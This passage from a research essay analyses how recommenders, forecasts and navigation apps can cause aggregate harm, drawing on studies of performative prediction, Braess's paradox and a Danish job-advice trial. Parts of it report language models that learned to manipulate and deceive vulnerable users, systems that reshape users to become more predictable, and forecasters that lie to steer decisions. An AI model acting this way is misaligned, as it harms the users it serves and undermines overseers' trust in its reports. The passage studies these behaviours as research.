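Researchers had a version of this argument about social media on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that services such as Facebook and YouTube optimise clicks and time spent, which are only weakly related to what users care about. They proposed aligning recommenders with what users would want if they had more information and time to think, and hoped this work would later help researchers align far more capable AI systems.

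Their estimate of the damage starts from the 2.4 billion hours a day that people spend on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time each year. If poor recommendations make that time 1 percent worse, the annual loss is equivalent to a million years of healthy life. The 1 percent is an assumption, and Vendrov wrote that he had very little confidence in the numbers. Even if the figure is right, it is a sum of separate losses, not an aggregate harm. Their definition of alignment also mostly concerns one user at a time, so a recommender could meet it for every user and still cause harm in aggregate, as the commuters' app does.

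Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, found the evidence of harm poor, since many of the supposed problems seem to be older than recommenders. He also saw little connection with AI alignment. In his view, its core feature is that a system acts deliberately and makes plans in situations it hasn't met before, which recommenders don't do. The post's authors conceded in a note added in 2021 that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative", but they disagreed with him about alignment. They replied that a growing minority of recommenders use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error to maximise a reward, and that these can carry out new sequences of actions toward an objective. Shah answered that most such systems are better described as repeating what worked before.

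This disagreement matters for inner misalignment, which requires a system that searches or plans, but not for aggregate harm. The commuters' app only forecasts two travel times, and the loss comes from how drivers respond to the forecasts. If Shah is right, studying recommenders may teach little about advanced AI, but recommenders could still leave people worse off.

Other comments on Vendrov and Nixon's post show that whether a recommender counts as aligned depends on the standard used. An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender did not know what "aligned" meant or how to measure it, but argued that people surely preferred the recommendations to random ones and that Netflix, which earns money from subscriptions, already had a reason to offer what people would pay for. This argument defends the product by its value to each customer separately, and it would apply equally well to the commuters'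 app. Another reader wrote that the algorithms already did what their creators intended, so the problem was political and required coordination, not research. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, this reader considered the problem a social failure, while Vendrov and Nixon had considered it a technical one.

One of Shah's hypothetical cases is closer to aggregate harm than anything in the post. He imagined a feed that users can steer in plain language. People ask for examples of how terrible their political opponents are, the feed provides them, and polarisation rises far more than it did under the old algorithm. Each user gets what they asked for but is harmed by living among others who did the same. Shah offered the case as a warning that well-meant improvements can backfire, not as a prediction.

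Some researchers object to focusing on users' decisions at all. They argue that privacy rules and better controls would leave the main problem in place. Few people change their settings, and most would not withhold personal data if doing so made the feed useless. More importantly, by the time a user picks a post, the system has already discarded nearly everything the user might have picked. Someone who dislikes the remaining options can't easily take their friends to another network, and slow damage may go unnoticed for years.

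This is a strong reason not to treat a click as proof of consent, but it does not by itself show aggregate harm, because the only user of a bad recommender could also suffer from having too few options. The two problems overlap when other people's behaviour determines those options. A recommender predicts what a new user will like from what similar users liked, so each person's clicks change what others see.

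### Systems that make their users easier to predict

The hardest case to classify is a system that becomes more accurate by changing people. A recommender that predicts clicks can improve by learning more about its users, but it can also influence them, or drive some of them away, until the remaining clicks are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call this second effect auto-induced distributional shift, a change in a system's inputs that the system itself causes. The shift is not always bad. For example, a collision alarm is meant to make drivers brake in time, which prevents the collision it predicted.

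Krueger and colleagues distinguish between an incentive that exists and one that affects what a system learns. An incentive to change users exists whenever changing them would raise the system's score. It stays hidden if the training procedure gives the system no way to learn from it, for example because each update depends only on the current prediction. They built two very simple tests, which they call unit tests, to find out when such an incentive stops being hidden.

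In one test, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the program predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Suppose both numbers normally have a variance of 1. A program that predicts zero for both has an expected squared error of 2 per round. After the first round, a program that always predicts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number has an expected squared error of about 1.25 on that number and none on the first, so predicting the second number badly lowers its total error.

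Ordinary training passed this test because each update reduces only the current error. Failures appeared when the researchers kept the same loss function but added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A copy that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets easier rounds, so it scores well and is more likely to be copied. Failures were more common with larger populations and more frequent replacement.

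In the other test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Its reward in each round is as follows.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round, but a program that always defects gets −1/2 each round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers wanted a program that considers only the current round, and so defects, because such a program has no reason to influence its future inputs. Ordinary training again passed the test, and population-based training often failed. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also failed in three of five runs, even without a population of copies. The program's previous move usually matched its current one, so cooperation tended to coincide with good rewards and looked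 better than it was.

To fix this, the researchers moved the programs between copies of the environment, so that a program that made future rounds easier did so for another program. This context swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, though the programs still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time when populations were small and replacement was very frequent.

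It did not work well in their third experiment, a simulated news recommender in which showing users an article makes them more interested in its topic, and users who like the top article come back more often. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Krueger and colleagues built the possibility of such shifts into the simulation, so the experiment shows that a training method can speed them up, but not that this has happened in any real news service.

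The simulated recommender fits none of the categories neatly. Inner misalignment describes it poorly, because the recommender is a one-layer network with no sign of its own goal. Outer misalignment fits better, since the designers wanted accuracy about existing users but the objective rewarded accuracy however it was achieved. However, the same objective produced acceptable behaviour under one training method and bad behaviour under another. Krueger and colleagues conclude that the choice of learning algorithm is part of the specification.

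The system also passes the test of being accurate for each user, but that result is suspect because the users it served badly have left and are no longer counted. Detecting this would require evaluating the system on everyone who was there at the start. The change in a remaining user's interests is not in itself an aggregate harm, because the same change could happen to someone who was the service's only user.

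### Measuring a change in taste

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) try to predict how a recommender would change its users before deployment and penalise the changes that look suspicious, instead of hiding the incentive. They argue that training a recommender to optimise only short-term results is not enough, because it can still push people's tastes in a consistent direction.

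Their method starts with records of what users saw and what they chose. A neural network learns to infer each user's current preferences from that history, using an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. The researchers then let a new recommender interact with simulated users and track how the users' preferences change. They judge these changes against a set of "safe shifts", which they trust not to be a problem. Their main candidate is how preferences would develop if the user saw random items, which they treat as roughly equivalent to having no recommender.

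The penalty compares how much a user values the chosen items, given the tastes the recommender has shaped, with how much the same user would have valued them under a safe shift. If a video is worth 0.9 in the first case and 0.3 in the second, it adds 0.6 to the total. A recommender does well if its users would also have liked its choices under a safe shift.

In the simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement drove users' preferences to a single point. A short-sighted recommender did the same to a lesser degree. When items were recommended at random, preferences stayed more varied and drifted in the opposite direction. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35 percent worse than the short-sighted one. The short-sighted one scored 40 percent worse than a recommender trained with the penalty, which still generated engagement.

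All these users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence real recommenders have. Their standard is deliberately cautious. If someone comes to love jazz because a service kept suggesting it, they have moved away from the random baseline, and the method would flag that change even if the person is grateful for it. Krueger and colleagues preferred to remove the incentive to change people rather than add an incentive to keep them the same, because people have good reasons to change.

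In such cases it is unclear whether a user gains by following a recommendation, because they may be better off by their new tastes but not by their old ones. The definition of aggregate harm doesn't settle which tastes to use, since u_i requires one fixed standard for how well a person is doing. By either standard, a loss to the user becomes an aggregate harm only if it spreads to other people, for example because film-makers stop making the films that fewer viewers now want.

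Researchers have since raised this concern about chatbots. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models trained to win approval from simulated users learned to manipulate them. When only 2 percent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify those users and behaved normally with the rest. The harm would barely change an average satisfaction score, and might even raise it. But each manipulated person is harmed separately, and would be even if they were the chatbot's only user.

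## Predictions that change the outcome they predict

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a bank charges a borrower more interest because it expects a default, the higher payments make default more likely. If an app forecasts a traffic jam, drivers may avoid the road and prevent it. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) traces the word to the philosophy of language, where a performative sentence such as "I promise" performs an action rather than describing one.

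A self-fulfilling prediction helps bring about the outcome it forecasts, and a self-defeating one helps prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a medical example of each. In the first, a hospital model flags patients who are likely to die, so doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment. The patients then die, and the forecast looks right even if they could have lived. In the second, a model flags patients who are likely to return soon after discharge. Staff follow up with them and fewer return, so the forecast looks wrong even though it helped.

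### Performative risk, stability and optimality

Ordinary training assumes that future cases will resemble past ones whichever model is in use. Perdomo and colleagues drop this assumption. Let θ stand for a model's internal numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people act on that model's predictions. If ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss on case z, its performative risk is

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

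This is the model's expected loss on the data that its deployment produces. Changing θ alters both the predictions and the outcomes engineers compare them with.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower expected loss on the data that the first model produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model again. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that it would itself produce.

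Perdomo and colleagues show with a biased coin that the two can differ. Their formula also fits a school that forecasts whether pupils will pass an exam. Half the pupils have strong records and half have weak ones. If the school forecasts 50 percent for everyone, 65 percent of the strong pupils and 35 percent of the weak ones pass. But forecasts encourage or discourage pupils, so for every 10 points that a group's forecast moves away from 50 percent, its pass rate moves 2.5 points in the same direction. The loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a pass as 1 and a fail as 0.

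| Forecast (strong / weak) | Actual pass rate (strong / weak) | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 65% / 35% | 0.250 |
| 65% / 35% | 68.75% / 31.25% | 0.216 |
| 70% / 30% | 70% / 30% | 0.210 |
| 80% / 20% | 72.5% / 27.5% | 0.205 |

If the school starts by forecasting 50 percent for both groups and retrains every year, its forecasts move to 65 and 35, then to 68.75 and 31.25, and settle at 70 and 30. That model is stable and exactly right about both groups. The optimal model forecasts 80 and 20, which is wrong by 7.5 points for each group. It has a lower loss because more extreme forecasts push the pass rates further from 50 percent, which makes each pupil's result less uncertain. If θ is the distance of the forecasts from 50 percent, the performative risk is 0.25 − 0.3θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.3. Retraining on the next year's data would replace the optimal model's forecasts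 with 72.5 and 27.5.

Neither model is designed to help pupils. Compared with a forecast of 50 percent for everyone, the stable model lowers the weak pupils' pass rate by 5 points and the optimal model lowers it by 7.5. In this example, the strong pupils gain as much as the weak ones lose. If only the weak pupils reacted to their forecasts, the stable model would forecast 65 percent for strong pupils and 30 percent for weak ones, and the overall pass rate would fall from 50 to 47.5 percent.

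*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) gives a more extreme case. Suppose the outcome is an illness. If the forecast probability is 50 percent or less, the true probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast, and otherwise it is one point lower. No fixed forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and slightly above 50 percent is right on average. This forecaster is also stable, yet has an expected squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible here. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent both achieve the best possible error, 0.01, so performative risk gives no reason to prefer either, even though the first leaves 1 percent of people ill and the second leaves 99 percent ill.

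The app from the two-road example has the same problem. When everyone takes the lane, the app's prediction loss is zero, so it is both stable and optimal, yet the group loses 1,450 minutes a day. Perdomo notes that designers can choose a loss that rewards good outcomes instead of accurate forecasts. They then have to decide which outcomes are good, and for whom.

Social scientists long doubted whether a public forecast could be accurate. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that a forecast can be correct even when people react to it. If the true probability of an event changes smoothly as the forecast rises from 0 to 100 percent, it must equal the forecast at some point. Perdomo shows that forecasters can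 also find such predictions from data, often about as easily as in ordinary machine learning. His method works even when the reaction jumps at a threshold, as when a school gives extra help to every student below a cut-off.

Simple retraining needs stronger assumptions to settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does so if the loss is smooth and curves upward strongly enough around its minimum, and if small changes to the model cause only small changes in the data. If any one of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Under similar conditions, stable models are close to optimal ones, but Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that in general a stable model can be far from optimal. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a firm can check whether its model is stable using only the data that model produces. To check whether it is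 optimal, the firm would have to know how people would react to every other model.

A trial on a small group may not settle this either. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hypothetical company that tests a routing app in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the test users behave as predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The researchers prove limits on how large the resulting error can be. When they applied one of these limits to German employment records, it became looser as more job seekers were assigned to training because of their predicted risk. An agency that uses predictions to change more people's lives can therefore be less sure what its data show about everyone else.

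### A medical model that stays accurate while patients do worse

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, ask when a medical model can harm patients without losing accuracy. By accuracy they mean discrimination, the ability to rank patients correctly. They measure it by the area under the curve, or AUC. For a survival model, this is the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

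The paper's main example is a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage disease. The treatment has side effects, so the centre decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live longest. Its researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the centre stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

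Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumours and 100 have fast-growing ones. With radiotherapy, 70 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 50 of those with fast-growing tumours survive six months. Without it, the numbers are 70 and 30.

| Who gets radiotherapy | Survivors, slow-growing (of 100) | Survivors, fast-growing (of 100) | Total survivors | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |
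| Only patients with slow-growing tumours | 70 | 30 | 100 | 0.70 |
| Only patients with fast-growing tumours | 70 | 50 | 120 | 0.60 |

Under the new rule, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC rises because the patients whom the model ranked lower now do even worse, which makes the two groups easier to tell apart. The opposite rule would have halved the number of treatments without causing any additional deaths, but left the AUC at 0.60.

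The formal result covers a simple setting with one treatment, one yes-or-no outcome and one yes-or-no feature, such as tumour growth, that divides patients into two groups. Doctors used to treat everyone or nobody, and now treat only patients whose predicted probability is above a threshold. The new rule treats the two groups differently, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the treatment never lowers the probability of the predicted outcome in either group, the AUC cannot fall after deployment, but patients may still be harmed. When the outcome is good, such as survival, the new rule does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that the treatment helped, or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts. Neither condition depends on how accurate the model was on past data, so a good validation study cannot rule out harm.

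A model's AUC can fall because its predictions helped patients. Suppose a model predicts heart attacks, and doctors who previously treated nobody start giving a preventive drug to the high-risk group. If the drug cuts heart attacks in that group from 20 in 100 to 10 in 100, and the low-risk group also has 10 in 100, the AUC drops from 0.60 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. A hospital that judged the model by AUC alone might switch it off, even though using it prevented ten heart attacks.

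Calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match the actual rates, gives a better warning. The cancer model predicted 50 percent survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 30 percent of them now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that in their setting a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to outcomes. It either changed no one's treatment or changed treatment only where the treatment has no effect. But the warning disappears if the centre retrains the model. The new model correctly predicts 30 percent survival, and the centre still withholds radiotherapy. The model is now performatively stable, and because no patient with a fast-growing tumour gets radiotherapy, new records cannot show that it would help.

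This is not an aggregate harm as defined earlier. The decision based on the prediction harms a patient with a fast-growing tumour, and would harm them just as much if they were the centre's only patient. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that offers a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body only to patients with at least a 10 percent chance of survival. Excluding stem-cell transplant patients under this rule could lower their survival further, and the hospital might not notice if better machines later made treatment worthwhile for them. But if machines are scarce, excluding one patient may free a machine for another, and a full count has to include the effects on both patients.

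Van Amsterdam and colleagues' study used no patient data, so it does not show how often such harm occurs. In their simulations, treatment effects did not have to be extreme for a harmful model's AUC to stay stable or rise, and it sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors do use predictions in this way. For example, the Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer is meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment that doctors expect to be futile. Withholding treatment may often be the right decision, but establishing that requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without the score, however accurate it is.

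### A warning that defeated itself

In September 2026, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari of the University of Tokyo reported an experiment in which a forecast failed because its audience believed it. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* describes how 50 AI agents chose between two identical roads for a daily commute. A road used by n of the N commuters takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so an even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI language model. It received the rules, its own road and travel time on each of the previous five days, a daily broadcast, and an instruction to consider how others might react to the same information.

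The researchers compared four conditions, with ten runs of 60 rounds for each. With no broadcast, nearly all the agents switched roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth and the average trip took 96 minutes. When the broadcast reported both roads' travel times from the previous day, the average was 71 minutes. When it only named the road that had been less crowded, the average was 64 minutes. The fourth condition added a warning to this tip that many drivers were expected to see the same information and switch to that road, which might then become congested. With the warning, the average trip took 95 minutes.

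About 96 percent of the agents stayed on the crowded road because they expected a rush to the other road, which did not happen. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, while an agent that switched alone would need only 26.4 minutes. This is not an equilibrium, since almost any agent could have saved more than an hour by switching. The pattern still held when the researchers extended the runs to 100 rounds.

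The warning proved false, since only about 4 percent of the agents took the road that was supposed to fill up. Each agent that heeded the warning lost time by doing so. The experiment therefore meets neither the accuracy condition for aggregate harm nor the condition of individual gain, whereas the commuters' case meets both. In each case, however, many travellers responded to the same information in the same way.

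The effect also depended on how many agents received the warning. In groups of 20 where the unwarned agents saw the previous day's travel times, warning five agents reduced the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 raised it to 95. About 70 percent of the unwarned agents chose the road that had been emptier, and almost none of the warned agents did, so a group containing both kinds divided more evenly between the roads.

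The warning had less effect on other models, adding about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, and neither got stuck on one road. When GPT-5.4 mini was allowed to reason before answering, trips under the warning averaged 70 to 75 minutes. More reasoning did not always help, as the newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, got stuck even without the warning, and its trips averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone. One rewording of the warning also weakened its effect on GPT-5.4 mini. The 31-minute increase is therefore specific to one model, setting and wording, although the warning pushed all three companies' models in the same direction in most settings.

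The researchers also recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. The average trip took 62.0 minutes in the groups that saw the previous day's travel times and 61.8 in those that saw the tip and warning, about the same as if everyone had chosen a road by coin flip. Some people consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced. No human group saw the tip without the warning, so the experiment cannot show how the warning affected people. The people were also paid for short trips and played at a different time from the agents, so the two can only be compared loosely.

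Another 240 people shared the roads with GPT-5.4 mini agents, and everyone saw the tip and warning.

| Group of 20 | Average trip, agents (min) | Average trip, people (min) | Average trip, everyone (min) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 agents, 15 people | 61.2 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| 10 agents, 10 people | 66.5 | 57.2 | 61.9 |
| 15 agents, 5 people | 80.2 | 43.5 | 71.0 |

As the number of agents rose, people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided, reaching 91 percent of the time with 15 agents. They didn't need to understand why the road was empty. They were poor at guessing the number of agents, and in groups with 5 agents they thought on average that 63 percent of the players were AI. The people's choices lowered the group's average time far below the 96 minutes of an all-agent group, but most of the remaining delay fell on the agents. If those agents had been travelling for clients, the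 clients would have borne that delay. Traffic data would be needed to tell whether anything similar happens on real roads, since the game had only two identical roads and its prompts encouraged every agent to think about the others.

### Forecasts that depend on what people do

In some situations, no correct forecast exists, however good the forecaster. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. A government imposes social distancing if the forecast probability of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, and any other forecast leads to many, so every forecast is wrong.

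The solution is to forecast the outcome separately for each possible response: many cases without distancing, and few with it. Both statements are true, and they remain true whatever the government does after reading them. Let F be the forecast, A the response and Y the outcome. The method works if

P(Y | A, do(F)) = P(Y | A),

where do(F) means that the forecaster issues F. In words, once the response is known, the forecast has no further influence on the outcome. Boeken and colleagues call this forecast-invariance. They prove that if a forecaster knows only which variables affect which, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the response cuts off every path from the forecast to the outcome.

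For the cancer centre, a conditional forecast would give the survival rate for fast-growing tumours as 50 percent with radiotherapy and 30 percent without, and for slow-growing tumours as 70 percent either way. Doctors could then see whom to treat. But the centre had always treated everyone, so its records had no figures for untreated patients. Boeken and colleagues' result on learning such forecasts from data assumes that every response sometimes occurs.

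The forecaster may also have a reason to lie. Suppose a company will choose whichever of two product launch plans has the higher forecast chance of success. Plan A has a 50 percent chance and plan B has 25 percent. If the company penalises the forecaster by squared error, an honest forecast leads to plan A and an expected penalty of 0.25. If the forecaster falsely gives plan A a 20 percent chance, the company picks plan B, and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. No one discovers the lie because the company never tries plan A. The forecaster gains by steering the company toward the more predictable outcome, much as a recommender can gain by making its users more predictable.

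Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this in general, even under forecast-invariance. One of their remedies is to reward the forecaster mainly for how well the decision turns out, with a small bonus for accuracy. Another is to estimate how unpredictable the outcome was and subtract that from the penalty, so that an easy target no longer improves the score. Both remedies need assumptions that may be hard to justify, and the researchers say so about forecast-invariance in particular. People may react to a forecast in ways nobody thought to include in A.

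On a road, A has to include everyone's choices, because a forecast affects each driver's trip through what the other drivers do. In Ezaki and colleagues' game, a correct conditional forecast would be that a road takes 60 minutes with 25 drivers and about 25 minutes with three. That forecast holds whatever the agents do, but each agent still has to guess how many others will take the same road. The commuters with the narrow lane would not have to guess, because their lane is faster however many of them use it. A correct conditional forecast would therefore still lead all hundred into it.

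## Correct advice about scarce roads and jobs

A road gets slower with each driver who takes it, and a vacancy gets harder to win with each applicant. Economists call this congestion, meaning that each person gets less from something as more people use it. Advice to take a road or apply for a job can therefore be right for the first person who follows it but worthless to the thousandth. Nearly all the evidence on roads comes from theory and simulation, while the evidence on jobs includes a large randomised trial.

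### A shortcut that slows everyone

The commuters with the narrow lane lost time because the app broke a habit. In a paradox that the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, drivers lose time even though there is no such habit to break, because everyone already takes the best route they know.

Suppose a hundred drivers travel from a suburb to a town by two routes. The northern route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the southern route is the reverse. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes 0.4 minutes multiplied by the number of drivers on it. With fifty drivers on each route, every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes, and no driver can save time by switching.

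An app then shows drivers a two-minute link between the midpoints of the two routes. Drivers who use it travel on both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. The first driver to try it reaches the town in about 42 minutes. If x drivers use the link and the rest divide evenly between the old routes, a trip using the link takes 42 + 0.4x minutes and a trip on an old route takes 65 + 0.2x minutes.

| Drivers using the link | Trip by the link (min) | Trip by an old route (min) | Total for all 100 (min) |
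|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 65 | 6,500 |
| 10 | 46 | 67 | 6,490 |
| 50 | 62 | 75 | 6,850 |
| 60 | 66 | 77 | 7,040 |
| 100 | 82 | none | 8,200 |

The link is faster no matter how many drivers use it, so the app's advice is correct at every adoption rate. But the group loses time once more than 15 drivers follow the advice, and once 58 do, even the followers have longer trips than before anyone knew about the link.

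In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) examine when this can happen. In their model, each group of drivers knows about some of the roads and takes the fastest route that uses only those roads. An informational Braess paradox occurs when a group learns about more roads and its own trips get longer as a result. Braess's original paradox, in which building a new road makes trips longer, is the special case where all drivers have the same information.

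The paradox is possible only in networks of certain shapes. It can't occur if every route has a stretch of road that no other route uses, or if the network consists of several such networks joined end to end. When informed drivers move to new routes in a network like this, at least one of the routes they left must have less traffic than before. They can still go back to it, so they can't end up worse off. In every other network, the paradox occurs for some set of travel times. The network in the example above doesn't meet this condition because a driver could also use the link in the opposite direction, travelling on both wide roads, and that route has no stretch of its own.

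Few real road networks pass the test, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that route guidance may make traffic worse. The theorem gives only limited support for this conclusion, because it proves that some travel times would produce the paradox, not that the travel times on any actual network do. The researchers also prove that differences in information don't raise the maximum inefficiency of selfish routing. In the example, the average trip at full adoption is 1.26 times as long as the best possible average, which is below the maximum of 4/3 for travel times that rise linearly with traffic.

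Passing the test doesn't rule out aggregate harm either, because the theorem covers only the drivers who learn something. Suppose half the commuters in the two-road example know only the lane and half know only the 61-minute road. If an app tells the second half about the lane, their trips shorten by a minute, so there is no paradox, but the other half's trips lengthen from 30 minutes to 60.

These results describe where traffic settles if everyone knows the travel times exactly, but real drivers rely on experience or an app. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, simulated individual vehicles with each source of information and found that the paradox could still occur.

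Toso, Frasca and Kibangou (2023), in *Potential detrimental effects of real-time route recommendations in traffic networks*, add a limit on how many cars can enter a road per hour. In their model, some drivers follow an app's live recommendations and the others divide between two routes in fixed proportions. Suppose 2,000 cars an hour need to travel, and the faster route can take 1,000 and the slower one 1,500. If 1,400 drivers an hour head for the faster route, 400 join a queue at its entrance, while the slower route has room for 900 more. The app compares only the travel times on the routes themselves, so the queue doesn't change its advice. This outcome is most likely when many drivers have the app and nearly all follow it. An app that ignores a growing queue gives inaccurate advice about the whole trip, and a better forecast could correct that, though it would not help the drivers in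 the Braess example.

### Simulated traffic in Florence, Milan and Rome

Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The Traffic Concentration Effects of Urban Navigation Services*, used simulated traffic to test the routes that navigation services recommend. They estimated morning rush-hour trips from the GPS records of private cars and requested routes for them from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom. They ran the trips through SUMO, an open-source program that simulates each car, including queues at junctions and traffic lights. They raised the share of cars following a service from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten points, and ran each step ten times with different cars chosen at random.

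Route diversity, the number of road segments that at least one car used, rose slightly at low adoption and then fell. At full adoption, it was lower than at no adoption by 12 to 14 percent in Florence, 4 to 7 percent in Milan and 10 to 14 percent in Rome. Traffic moved to highways and other main roads. In Florence, these roads' share of carbon dioxide emissions rose from 18 to 36 percent.

The loss seems to come from drivers getting in each other's way, rather than from less variety in routes in itself. When the researchers sent all cars from one corner of an artificial grid to another, route variety and emissions both kept falling as adoption rose. Emissions stopped falling only when the researchers added a second stream of cars that crossed the first.

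In heavy traffic, the effect on emissions differed between cities:

| City | Emissions per car as adoption rises, in heavy traffic |
|---|---|
| Florence | Lowest at 70 to 80 percent adoption, after which part of the saving disappears |
| Milan | 19 to 22 percent lower at full adoption with Google Maps and TomTom; with Bing Maps and Mapbox, about 12 percent lower at 60 to 70 percent adoption, then a smaller saving |
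| Rome | Lowest at 20 to 70 percent adoption, depending on the service; later higher than with no adoption for four of the six services, by 0.5 to 9.1 percent |

Emissions rose above the level without navigation services only in some of the Rome simulations. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest this is because the services sent Rome's drivers to main roads that were already busy, whereas Milan's main roads had spare capacity. TomTom's eco-routing, which considers fuel as well as time, followed a similar pattern to the other services. A route that saves fuel for one car may not do so when many cars take it.

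Most of these results show a benefit compared with a city without navigation services, but many show a loss compared with the best adoption rate. They also concern emissions rather than drivers' travel times, so they don't establish that each driver gained by following the advice.

### What simulations leave out

Nobody observed Florence without navigation services, so the baseline is a guess about how unguided drivers behave. Each simulated driver takes the fastest route after the program multiplies the travel time on every road segment by a random number between 1 and 5. The pattern held when the researchers changed the upper limit to 3 or 7, but real drivers may depart from this rule in other ways.

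The recommendations were also based on typical traffic for the time of day, so they didn't respond to jams that formed in the simulation. Cornacchia and colleagues think that live traffic data would interact with drivers' choices to make concentration worse, and that their results are probably underestimates. But live data could also reduce concentration by directing some drivers away from a jam.

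Simulations can differ in the sign of the effect as well as its size. In Google's simulation of Salt Lake City, which Cornacchia and colleagues cite, the company's routing cut travel time by 6.5 percent and carbon dioxide emissions by 1.7 percent. Google has an interest in that result, but the city, the traffic and the assumed behaviour of unguided drivers could also explain the difference.

Field evidence could settle some of this, but it is scarce. Residents and officials have documented jams on particular streets, as in Leonia, but a jam on one street doesn't show what happened to congestion overall. Cornacchia and colleagues give three reasons why a better test is difficult: a company experimenting on its own users would not see the other cars, accidents and roadworks make it hard to repeat an experiment under the same conditions, and a citywide test would need drivers' consent. A full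 account would also include trips that people no longer make by car. When Google Maps began to show live bus and train times, public transport gained passengers, some of whom had previously driven.

### A Danish trial that varied how many people got advice

Researchers in Denmark ran such a test for jobs, where congestion works slightly differently because advice can stop being right once too many people follow it. Suppose 100 unemployed cooks apply for 20 cooking jobs, while only four people apply for ten canteen manager jobs. A website correctly tells some of the cooks that canteens are short of applicants.

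| Cooks who switch | Chance of a job, canteen applicants | Chance of a job, remaining cooks | Jobs filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 20% | 24 |
| 6 | 100% | 21% | 30 |
| 20 | 42% | 25% | 30 |
| 30 | 29% | 29% | 30 |
| 50 | 19% | 40% | 30 |

The first six cooks to switch fill jobs that would have stayed empty. After that, each cook who switches only adds to the competition, and once about thirty have switched, cooks do better if they ignore the advice. The cooks who stay benefit throughout.

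Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2022), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, ran their trial on the website of the Danish public employment service, which everyone on unemployment benefit must visit at least once a week. It covered all 92,098 people receiving the benefit on 17 March 2019. Each person had already listed the occupations they were looking for. The researchers assigned people at random to one of four versions of a panel on their home page:

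- The recommendation group saw up to three other occupations. The researchers chose these from the five most common moves that unemployed people from the same occupation had made into new jobs between 2013 and 2016. For example, a canteen manager might see chef or kitchen staff.
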